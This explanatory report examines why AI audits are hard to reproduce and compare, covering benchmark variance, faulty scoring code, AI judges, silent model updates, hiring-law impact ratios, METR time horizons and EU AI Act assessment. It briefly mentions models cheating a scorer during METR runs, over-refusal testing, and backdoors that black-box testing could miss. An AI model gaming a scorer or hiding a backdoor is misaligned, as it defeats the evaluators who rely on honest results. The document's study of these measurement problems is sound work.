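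The researchers kept only prompts that at least one model had got wrong, so the 86% does not estimate reliability in ordinary use. Across the 18 models, about half the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six tries, and a second auditor would very likely find those failures again. The rest came from prompts that a model got right only some of the time. On those, two auditors who each ask once can get different results even if neither makes a mistake.

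Auditors should therefore ask each question several times and report the spread. Bjarnason and colleagues also recommend calculating beforehand how many runs are needed to detect a difference large enough to matter. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so chance could easily explain a 2-point gap between two auditors. If each auditor averages ten runs, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.7 points, and chance alone would rarely produce a 2-point gap.

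### Wording and test software

Small changes to a question can matter more than chance. In one group of four related prompts on spatial reasoning from Kelly and colleagues, the 18 models got one variant wrong on 78 of 108 tries and the other three wrong on only 11 of 324. An auditor who used only that variant would conclude that most of these models can't do the task, while an auditor who used any of the others would conclude that nearly all of them can. Using several versions of each question makes the result depend less on which one the auditor happens to choose. Auditors should also publish the exact text they sent.

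The test software involves further choices, which an auditor may not notice. In *SafetyRepro*, Li and colleagues ran the same model through three widely used packages with the same nominal settings. The scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 points on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias.

The packages measured slightly different things. One calculated how likely the model was to write each possible answer in full, while another calculated how likely it was to write the letter A, B or C. Each package also drew its own sample of questions. The spread therefore doesn't show that any package is faulty. But two auditors could both truthfully report that they had tested the model on BBQ and give scores more than 20 points apart.

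Results also depend on the settings within a single package. Li and colleagues tried 48 combinations of prompt template, worked examples, temperature and scoring method on XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless requests. An auditor could have ranked the three models in any of the six possible orders by choosing among these combinations. One order appeared only when the researchers included the highest temperature. The models were also small and compressed to fit a consumer graphics card, so larger models may be more stable. An auditor can guard against this sensitivity to settings by fixing them before seeing any scores, or by reporting the results under every reasonable combination.

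### Five faults that the numbers did not reveal

The same three researchers found more serious problems when they checked their own work. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, had set out to test whether five safety benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, using two open models. They edited the questions in ways that shouldn't affect the score, such as changing the punctuation, and in ways that changed the point of the question, then compared the results. Five kinds of fault turned up, none of them visible in the final numbers:

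- Some edits never reached the model. The program changed the answer labels, but the script that built the prompts ignored the change.
- The program could not read many of the model's replies.
- The scoring did not follow the benchmark's rules. One model scored 0.99 on a test of stereotyping, which looked like excellent fairness, but the program had marked the stereotyped sentence as the right answer.
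- The error bars were wrong, because the calculation treated each question and its edited version as unrelated.
- The measure did not suit one benchmark. A fair model shouldn't change its answers on BBQ when the question names a different group, but the measure rewarded change.

The unreadable replies show how such a fault can mislead. The researchers used a text-matching rule to extract the chosen answer from each reply to TruthfulQA. For one model, the rule could read only 44% of the replies, and the program counted the other 56% as wrong. Suppose a model answers correctly in 60% of its replies, and this rate is the same for readable and unreadable replies. Its score would be 26% (0.44 × 0.60). If a new question format made 66% of the replies readable, the score would rise to 40%, and the auditor would report that the model was very sensitive to format even though its answers were no better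 than before.

A second auditor who reran the same code would get the same wrong number. One who wrote new code might get a different number but would have to look at the raw replies to find out why.

One fault appeared during the repairs, in the new scoring code for ToxiGen, a hate speech benchmark. The code requested the model's 50 most likely next tokens, but these usually didn't include the ones it needed to compare. It then fell back on a default answer, so edits to the format and wording seemed to have exactly zero effect. The researchers noticed only because they inspected the probabilities behind each result.

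Li and colleagues then used six checks to grade their ten results, one for each pairing of model and benchmark. Three results were ineligible because the edits or the measure did not fit the benchmark. Three relied on a scoring method that nobody had validated, two failed numerical checks, and two counted as exploratory. None could reach the top grade, "confirmatory", partly because two checks were not yet in force. One requires auditors to state how each benchmark's scores should respond to the edits, and the other requires a test after every repair. Enforcing both could have promoted only the two exploratory results, since the other eight had other problems.

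This was one project with two small models, so it can't show how common such faults are. But it gives a second auditor good reason to ask for raw replies as well as scores.

### Who marks the answers

Two auditors who review the same replies can still disagree about which ones are harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares eight automatic evaluators on 1,040 responses from two Llama models under attack. The evaluators counted between 1.9% and 7.7% of the responses as successful attacks, while human labelers counted 4.6%. All eight evaluators agreed on 928 responses. The remaining 112 included 39 of the 48 successes that the human labelers identified.

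Similar totals can hide this kind of disagreement. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 58 responses, or 5.6%, which is close to the human figure. But 45 of those 58 were not successes, and the tool missed 35 of the 48 successes. The success rate also depends on the cutoff. When a judge rated harmfulness from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%.

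Other studies also report poor results. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) reports agreement of 0.232 among seven AI safety judges, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared AI judges with 6,442 human-verified labels and found that, on average, they did only slightly better than chance in adversarial tests. But the best evaluator in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, a model that answered yes or no using written criteria, reached agreement of 0.81 with human labels. An auditor who chooses and instructs the judge carefully can therefore do much better than average.

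Human graders need checking too. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a study in computing education in which 28 graders used the same marking guide. They showed almost no agreement with one another and were inconsistent when they regraded work they had already graded.

Marking is easier when each question has a definite answer. Kelly and colleagues had an AI model mark replies against reference answers, then had another company's model review the replies marked wrong. The second model flagged only 3% of these as possibly right. It didn't review the replies marked right, so it couldn't catch wrong answers that the first model had accepted.

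Marking can be consistent and still be bad. *From Subjective Judgments to Auditable Standards* (Kong and Cao, 2026) used two small AI models, under fixed settings, to judge how repetitive web pages were. Both models produced recurring outputs. But the paper withheld both sets of scores, because one model did not back its judgements with enough evidence from the page and the other did not return them in the required form.

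To measure a judge's errors, an auditor can have at least two people label a random sample of answers independently. If the human labels are sound, the judge's detection rate and false alarm rate allow a correction:

corrected rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, the judge Llama Guard 3 correctly flagged 45 of the 48 successful attacks (94%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the other 992 responses (2%). If it flagged 10% of another model's answers, the corrected attack success rate would be about 8.7%. If it flagged 2%, all of them might be false alarms. The correction assumes the judge's error rates stay the same across models, so auditors should label a new sample for each model they test. They should also publish the raw answers, so that others can mark them again even if the supplier has withdrawn the judge.

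### When the model changes between audits

A second auditor may unknowingly test a different model under the same name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer their models through an API, an interface that lets other programs send queries. None published enough information for an outsider to verify that the model answering the queries was the one in its safety evaluation. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. An audit report that gave only that name would not identify which release the auditor had tested.

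DeepSeek announced those releases, but if a company changes a model without saying so, outsiders may not notice, because they rarely monitor APIs for changes, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). The paper proposes a cheap test that compares the probabilities a model assigns to words at different times and can detect a change as small as a single step of fine-tuning. If a model's weights are public, an auditor can avoid the problem by downloading and running the model, though the audit then covers the downloaded model and not the service that customers use.

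Many services don't reveal those probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes a test that needs only the text. The auditor searches for prompts on which the model's two most likely first words are almost equally probable. Even a slight change to the model can make such a prompt produce mostly one of the words instead of both about equally often. The researchers tried the test on 131 commercial services. It cost about a thirtieth as much as the best alternative that uses only text.

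An auditor could save the answers to a few such prompts with the audit, and a second auditor could rerun the prompts before starting. If the answers differ, the two audits may describe different models.

Providers could make this investigation unnecessary. Replicate, which hosts models, identifies each version by a fingerprint computed from its contents and lets customers query old versions. A second auditor who uses the same fingerprint can be confident of testing the same version.

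### Testing until something turns up

Auditors looking for faults often don't follow a fixed plan. They try some inputs, follow up anything suspicious, and stop when they find something or run out of money. This is a sensible way to search, but it invalidates ordinary significance tests. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the auditor fixes the sample size in advance and looks at the result once. An auditor who looks after each of ten equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 19% chance. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that an auditor who keeps looking indefinitely is certain to get a false alarm. A second auditor who runs a planned test will often fail to confirm a fault found this way.

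Anytime-valid methods keep the chance of a false alarm below a set limit whenever the auditor stops. Zhou and colleagues do this by treating the audit as a series of bets. Suppose a vendor says that its chatbot answers at least 90% of questions correctly in every sizeable category. The auditor starts with 1 point and bets that the rate in some category is only 70%. After each answer, the auditor multiplies the points by the probability of that result at 70%, divided by its probability at 90%:

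right answer: 0.7 / 0.9 ≈ 0.78

wrong answer: 0.3 / 0.1 = 3

If the true rate is exactly 90%, the points stay level on average, because 0.9 × (0.7 / 0.9) + 0.1 × 3 = 1. If it is higher, they shrink on average. So if the vendor is right, the auditor can't raise the average final total above 1 by choosing which categories to test or when to stop. If more than 5% of audits reached 20 points, auditors could stop there and average more than 1. The chance of ever reaching 20 when the vendor is right is therefore at most 5%, and an auditor who gets there can stop and reject the vendor's statement.

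If four of the first nine answers are wrong, the total is 3⁴ × (0.7 / 0.9)⁵, or about 23, and the auditor can stop. If only three are wrong, the total is about 6, and the auditor has to continue or leave the question open. A second auditor can then continue the test by asking the same chatbot new questions, starting from 6 points instead of 1, and the combined test is still valid.

The auditor has to choose each category before seeing the answers, draw questions from it at random, and count every answer. Zhou and colleagues reached a conclusion after as few as 20 answers. They tried the method on a language model that extracts facts, such as housing problems, from patients' notes. The model agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall but only 58% in the worst category. Their automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories.

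The method also allows an auditor to conclude that the audit has failed to find a fault, after asking a minimum number of questions set in advance. This is good evidence about the whole system only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any fault that exists. In the simulations, faulty systems often passed when the auditor's strategy was weak. Two auditors with different strategies can therefore reach opposite conclusions even if both do the statistics correctly.

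### What a second team needs

*ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how much disclosure helps. People tried to reproduce 1,463 results from 36 machine learning papers with published code, and succeeded with 70%. For another 12.5%, the code ran but gave incompatible numbers, and for about as many, it would not run because of missing files or bugs. AI agents then attempted the results that people had reproduced, and succeeded 76% of the time with the original code. They succeeded 93% of the time when given corrected code, instructions for setting up the software, scripts for launching each experiment and a guide to the choices behind them. These were research experiments, but auditors of language models face many of the same problems.

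To rerun an audit of a language model, a second team needs at least:

- the model's exact version, the company that served it and the dates of the queries
- every input as the auditor sent it, including any standing instructions, and how the auditor chose the inputs
- the temperature and other settings, and the number of tries per input
- every raw answer, including refusals and errors, and the rule for counting them
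- the code that ran and scored the test, with software versions
- the judge's version, instructions, cutoff and measured error rates
- the rule for stopping, and any tests that the auditor ran but left out of the results
- the faults that the auditor found in the test itself

For the last item, Li and colleagues propose recording how each fault appeared in the results, whether it was there from the start or was introduced by a repair, how the auditor fixed it, and how much the numbers changed.

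The rule for scoring refusals is easy to overlook. In Kelly and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of tries, and counting those refusals as failures lowered its consistency score from 67.4% to 63.0%.

Some inputs have to stay private, such as real job applications or questions that developers could train on, but the auditor can share them with the second team in confidence. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 prompts, so the public can rerun about a fifth of the test.

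Even with full disclosure, a second auditor can't repeat an audit on a model that is no longer available. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash while choosing their prompts, but Google retired it and redirected requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash before the evaluation began. Sometimes another company keeps a model available for longer. Abraham and Bucknall note that Anthropic stopped serving Claude 3 Haiku in April 2026, while Amazon's service listed it until September.

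A second auditor can re-mark the saved answers from a withdrawn model, try other cutoffs and check the arithmetic. But they can't find out whether a dangerous answer would recur, whether different wording would have prevented it, or whether the saved answers really came from that model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can still test for these things, and a developer that kept the weights could let an auditor do so.

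The same problem arises when a vendor replaces its hiring tool, because a rejected applicant may complain after the old version is gone. Employers should require vendors to keep a working copy of each version for as long as applicants can bring a claim.

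## Can results for different systems be compared?

A buyer might be unable to compare two vendors' audits even if a second auditor could repeat each one exactly. One auditor may have tested something that the other did not, or tested it under easier conditions.

### What has to be equal

To compare two hiring tools, auditors should give them the same applications, and to compare two language models, they should ask the same questions in the same wording. The audits should also cover the same parts of each system. Suppose one chatbot's model complies with 8% of harmful requests, but a separate filter blocks nine in ten of the resulting answers, so users get harmful answers to 0.8% of these requests. A rival chatbot has no filter, and its model complies with 3%. Testing only the models would favor the rival, even though its users get harmful answers more often.

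Testers can also get very different results from a language model by giving it better tools, clearer instructions or more attempts. If a model solves a task on 30% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in five attempts about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). It will appear better than a model that solves the task on 50% of attempts but gets only one.

A model that has seen some of the questions in training has another advantage. If it could answer 60% of a 100-question test without memorised answers but has memorised the answers to 20 questions, it will score about 68, ahead of a model that scores 65 without having memorised any. A hiring vendor could gain a similar advantage by tuning its tool to the applications that an auditor always uses.

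NIST's face recognition tests meet most of these conditions, because NIST runs every vendor's software on the same hidden photos. But even when systems are tested the same way, their results may not be comparable, because a method such as a lie detector may work better on one model than on another.

### The same ratio, different gaps

The metric can mislead even when everything else is equal. Suppose Tool A selects 40% of men and 32% of women, while Tool B selects 10% of men and 8% of women. Both have an impact ratio of 0.8, but the gap between the selection rates for men and women is 8 percentage points for Tool A and 2 percentage points for Tool B.

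Both figures are correct. With either tool, a woman's chance of selection is a fifth lower than a man's, so the tools are equally unfair by the ratio. But if 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, Tool A selects 80 fewer women than men, and Tool B selects only 20 fewer. The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts selections or rejections. Tool A rejects women 1.13 times as often as men, and Tool B rejects them 1.02 times as often.

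Although the two ratios are equal, Tool A's is also estimated more precisely. With 200 applicants of each sex, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.61 to 1.04 for Tool A and from 0.43 to 1.50 for Tool B. An auditor should therefore publish the selection rates and the number of applicants, so that readers can calculate either measure and its uncertainty.

### What New York City's law makes auditors compute

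These problems are easiest to see in practice under Local Law 144, because it makes many employers publish the same kind of figure. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) notes that an employer must post an audit summary on its website, including the data sources and the impact ratios for different groups, and that penalties start at $500. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating this law.

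The city's rules require ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The auditor compares selection rates if the tool selects applicants, and scoring rates if it scores them. A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above the median for everyone in the data.

The choice between these rates matters more than it may seem. Suppose men's and women's scores follow bell curves of the same width, with the men's average a quarter of a standard deviation higher. Three employers buy this tool and choose different cut-offs:

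| Men selected | Women selected | Gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72% | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 6% | 0.04 | 0.63 |

The tool is identical in all three rows. The employer that selects the fewest people has the worst ratio but the best gap.

The ratio of scoring rates would be 0.82 for all three employers, because scoring rates are based on the median score, which doesn't depend on where an employer sets its cut-off. This makes it easier to compare two scoring tools. But the strictest employer could publish a ratio of 0.82 even though women pass its cut-off at only 0.63 times the rate men do.

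*Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) argues that the median rule can't reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. As an extreme example, if 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 1.0, even if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and all of them are men. The paper criticises an earlier version of the rule, which compared average scores, for the same reason.

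### Pooled data and small groups

An auditor may combine historical data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on such an audit only if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. If there isn't enough historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, and the summary must explain where the data came from.

Pooling gives the auditor a larger sample but can badly distort the ratio. Suppose two employers each select men and women at the same rate. The first selects half of its applicants, who are 800 men and 200 women. The second selects a tenth of its applicants, who are 200 men and 800 women. Together they select 420 of 1,000 men and 180 of 1,000 women, so the pooled ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.43, although neither employer favours men. Pooling can also hide discrimination against women if they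 apply mostly to the employer that selects a larger share of its applicants.

The rules also let an auditor exclude from the ratios any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor must justify the exclusion and still report the number of people in the category and their selection or scoring rate. Excluding small categories is sensible because a ratio based on a handful of people is mostly noise. But the exclusion is optional, so two auditors with identical data could publish different lowest ratios.

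Groups just above the limit can still distort the comparison, because each group's rate is divided by the highest group's rate. If a group has 50 of the 2,000 applicants, the auditor has to include it. Suppose the tool selects half of every group in the long run. The rate in the group of 50 will still reach 60% or more by chance about one time in ten, and any group selected at 50% will then have a ratio of 0.83 or less.

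*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also don't specify whether an audit covers the tool alone, the whole hiring decision or some part of it. They don't specify how the auditor gets access to the tool or how to interpret the evidence either. If a recruiter reviews the tool's recommendations, an audit of the tool and an audit of the final decisions could produce quite different ratios.

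Some auditors do more than Local Law 144 requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) sets out criteria for such audits, which cover governance and risk assessment as well as the required figures. A vendor that passes one of these audits has shown more than a vendor that only published ratios, but both can truthfully say they had a bias audit under the law.

### Compliance with the hiring law

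*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count by Groves and colleagues, who found only 19 audits published in the law's first six months, so there were few to compare. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, analysed audits done under the law while building software to automate them. They sell that software, but the problems they list are plausible, including unreliable data, the choice of metrics and which demographic groups the audits cover.

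In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the city department that enforces the law had found one.

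The comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), explains part of the difference. The department had trouble spotting violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department did not adequately review the audits themselves, and that it has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

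Weak enforcement makes the published ratios harder to compare, because the employers that publish may not be typical. An employer that expects a poor ratio has a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool. The average published ratio could then look good while the worst tools go unaudited.

An employer can still use the law's figures to compare tools by asking each vendor to run its tool on the same past applications and select the same share of applicants. A job applicant who reads two employers' websites can't arrange this, so a higher ratio on one site doesn't show that the employer is fairer.

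### Joint tests by government institutes

Government AI institutes have studied how much results differ when different teams test the same language model. They do this through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In November 2024 the US, UK and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, multilingual skills and whether it invented facts when answering from a supplied text. They reported that small differences in method could affect the results.

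The next exercise tested whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, working with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). The teams gave two models with public weights more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. People and an AI judge marked the answers.

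The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI judge both varied with the language and the type of harm. A lower score in Telugu could therefore mean that the model was less safe in Telugu, that the translation had changed the question, or that the judge scored Telugu answers less accurately. Testing several models on the same prompts helps a little to separate these explanations. If only one model does worse in Telugu, the translation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If they all do, the testers need native speakers to check the prompts and the marking. The network recommended translations that fit the local culture, clearer instructions for human markers and more testing of the judge's instructions.

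The third exercise, in July 2025, moved on to agents. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Singapore's institute led the work on leaks and fraud, and the UK's led the cybersecurity work, for which the EU's AI Office and two other members ran the tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the aim as aligning the participants' approaches. The teams used both open and closed models and focused on problems of method, so the exercise is not a good source for ranking the models.

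Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes a joint test with South Korea of whether agents can complete ordinary multi-step office tasks without leaking sensitive data. Nobody attacks the agent, but it may leak a customer's details simply because it fails to recognise that they are sensitive. In a June report on the joint work, Singapore AISI (2026) warns that automated and human marking may disagree because people differ about what a task and its context require. Two countries with different privacy norms might mark the same email differently without either making a mistake.

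These exercises resemble the proficiency tests that water laboratories take, but they lack an assigned value, the reference result against which each laboratory is scored. When two institutes disagree about a model, the organiser knows that their methods differ but often can't tell which result is more accurate.

### Platform audits under the Digital Services Act

The institutes agree on their tests beforehand, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act leaves much of the detail of its audits to the firms involved. The Act requires very large online platforms to pay for an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites these audits as an example of how vague the legal meaning of "audit" remains.

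The Act, for instance, requires platforms to handle reports of illegal content in a "timely" and "diligent" way, but the firms chose their own criteria for testing this. Suppose one platform's audit defines "timely" as within a day and another's as within a week. The first platform would fail if it took two days, while the second would pass even if it took six.

The auditor gives one of three opinions on compliance: positive, positive with comments, or negative. The number of positive opinions a platform receives depends partly on how strict the criteria were, so these counts may not be comparable across platforms even though the reports share a format. Comparing how two audits defined and tested the same duty takes longer but is much more informative.

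### A common scale for language models

For language models, METR's time horizon is a better candidate for a common scale. It is the length of task a model can complete with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the time horizon is not how long a model can work on its own, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

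METR pays skilled contractors to do each task, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each model six times per task and fits a curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time in minutes, α reflects the model's ability and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so log₂ t = α/β. A model with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6 has a horizon of 2⁷, or 128 minutes, at 50% reliability. At 80% reliability, its horizon is about 26 minutes.

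The choice of reliability level can also change the order of two models. A second model with α = 6.5 and β = 1 has a 50% horizon of about 91 minutes, shorter than the other model's, but its 80% horizon of about 35 minutes is longer. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) compares METR's original method, which fits β separately for each model, with a version that uses one β for all models and so makes such reversals impossible. The shared β predicted results on unseen tasks better on 11 of 12 measures, but this doesn't rule out a real reversal between a particular pair of models.

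METR has a sensible way of giving each model a reasonable chance to show what it can do. It tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses software that suits it, and then runs the main test, so models don't all use the same software. Reviewers also look for runs in which a model cheated the scorer and check whether the model had enough tokens to finish.

The six runs add less information than they seem to. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's runs on the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, whereas independent runs with the fitted probabilities would have done so in about 60%. New tasks would therefore make METR's comparison of two models more precise than further runs would.

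A tenfold increase in horizon doesn't always represent the same improvement either. When Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine how difficulty rises with human time, they found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A model that goes from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same jump.

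The time humans need for a task may also be a poor scale outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own work on video understanding, where this time had little correlation with AI success, and a later study that found this time predicted success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

The human times are uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks use an expert's estimate because METR lacked valid measurements. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with different treatments of this uncertainty. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the time it takes horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every recalculation.

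If METR's human times are all twice what they should be, every horizon is also doubled, but the ratio between this year's model and last year's stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the ratio. ErnestScribbler notes that such an error could arise if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, and has asked METR for the data to check.

### Why measurement is getting harder

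METR also has to replace its tasks as models improve. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a January expansion of the suite from 170 tasks to 228, which slightly changed the quantity being estimated. Comparisons between old and new models should therefore use horizons from the same version of the suite.

The larger suite soon became inadequate for measuring the most capable models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of the tasks were that long, and more of the long ones had human completion times that were guessed rather than measured. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

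With so few long tasks, a model's position can depend on a handful of results. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) counted only 14 tasks in the range that then mattered most, so solving one or two more would lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Many were cybersecurity puzzles and machine learning tasks, which developers deliberately train their models to do. METR keeps some of its tasks private, which helps to stop models from memorising the answers but doesn't stop developers from training on similar tasks. A longer horizon may therefore reflect real improvement at those kinds of work but be weak evidence of improvement at others.

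Longer tasks are expensive to calibrate. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each task in a set of 50 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million.

METR published its latest results in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added tasks it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

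METR also added tasks that require judgement and are hard to score with a program. Models were weaker at these than at coding. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are closer to researchers' daily work, but the results depend on METR's judges. Another organisation would need to use the same judges, or show that its own judges mark in the same way, before comparing its scores with METR's.

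### Rankings, trends and thresholds

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that a benchmark can usually show which of two models is better, but not how much better, because a small difference in score may reflect a large difference in what the models can do, or the reverse. Claims that one model is "twice as capable" as another therefore need much more support than claims that it is better.

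Testers who give two models the same tasks should compare them task by task. Suppose Model A solves 10 more tasks than Model B. If A alone solved 20 tasks and B alone solved 10, then, treating the tasks as independent, chance would produce a lead at least that large for either model about 10% of the time. If A alone solved 10 and B alone solved none, the figure falls to 0.2%. The total scores are the same in both cases, so a reader who sees only the totals can't tell how secure the ranking is.

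Results for the same system over time are also fairly safe to compare if the tester keeps the tasks and scoring fixed. For example, an employer can save a set of applications and run it through each new version of its hiring tool. A change in the impact ratio would then come from the tool, not from a different mix of applicants.

Applying a threshold requires more accurate measurements than tracking a trend, because errors that cancel out in a trend don't cancel out when a single result is compared with a fixed limit. Suppose a regulator required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 8 hours. A model measured at 6 hours would be exempt, but if the measurement could be off by a factor of 2.3, the true horizon could be from 2.6 to 14 hours. The regulator would do better to examine models more closely above some lower threshold than to treat 8 hours as a precise limit.

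A threshold also has to concern the work people care about. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated to METR's scale with figures from AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' own. Someone who used a horizon from tidy tasks to decide what a model can be trusted to do at work could therefore be badly wrong. These ratios don't show that METR measured its tasks wrongly, since the companies' work was messier and the METR-scale figures were themselves estimates from another index.

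Testing systems on the work itself avoids this problem. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. Two of the models lead Epoch's index of general capability, but none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The index is a reasonable starting point for choosing a model, but an employer deciding whether to hand over a job should look at the test on real work, preferably the employer's own.

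## Do regulators accept black-box evidence?

A regulator has less freedom than an employer to decide which test of an AI system to trust, because the law often determines what evidence the regulator can demand and what that evidence has to prove.

Regulators can accept black-box results as part of the evidence or as sufficient on their own. New York City's hiring law comes close to treating them as sufficient, since an auditor can calculate every ratio the law requires from a tool's recorded decisions. Most of the newer laws treat them as only part of the evidence and also require documents or give someone a right to look inside the system.

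Failing a black-box test can be stronger evidence for a regulator than passing one. If an auditor sends a bank's hiring tool pairs of CVs that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's, and the tool repeatedly ranks the man higher, a regulator may need little else to conclude that the tool discriminates. If the tool treats the pairs alike, the regulator still doesn't know whether the vendor checked its training data or keeps proper records, and the law may require both.

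### Hiring software under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes hiring software as high-risk. Before selling it, the provider (the developer, or a company that sells the system under its own name) must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data, accuracy and human oversight.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of hiring software does the whole assessment itself, a procedure the Act calls internal control. *Annex VI*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, requires the provider to check its own quality management system, examine its own technical documentation and confirm that it developed the system as documented. Nobody outside the company has to query the tool or read the documents before an employer starts using it.

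Some providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, do have to involve an outsider. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, they can choose internal control if they have fully applied the official technical standards. Otherwise they need a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out what a notified body can examine, roughly in this order:

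1. the provider's technical documentation and quality management system
2. the data used to train, validate and test the system, where the body needs them
3. further evidence or tests from the provider, and the body's own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it
4. the trained model and its parameters, if all other reasonable means have proved insufficient

A notified body therefore starts with outside-the-box access, adds black-box tests if it needs them, and gets white-box access only as a last resort. Casper and colleagues' argument suggests that this order could miss a hidden backdoor. The system's documents may look fine and it may pass every test, so the body would have no reason to find those means insufficient and seek white-box access. This matters less for a narrow tool with a fixed task than for a language model.

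The Annex requires the body's own tests to be "adequate" but doesn't specify what they are. The provider chooses the body, but must declare that it has not filed the same application with another. This should make it harder for a provider to commission several assessments and use the most favorable. The provider must report planned changes that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether they require a new assessment. The body sends its conclusions and reasons to the provider, so a customer may see only the certificate.

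Under the EU AI Act, outsiders can use black-box results to prompt an investigation, but these results are only part of the evidence. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the national authority, so a group of rejected job applicants could submit the results of a test with paired CVs. The authority can demand the provider's documents and data, but it can demand source code only if testing and documents have proved insufficient.

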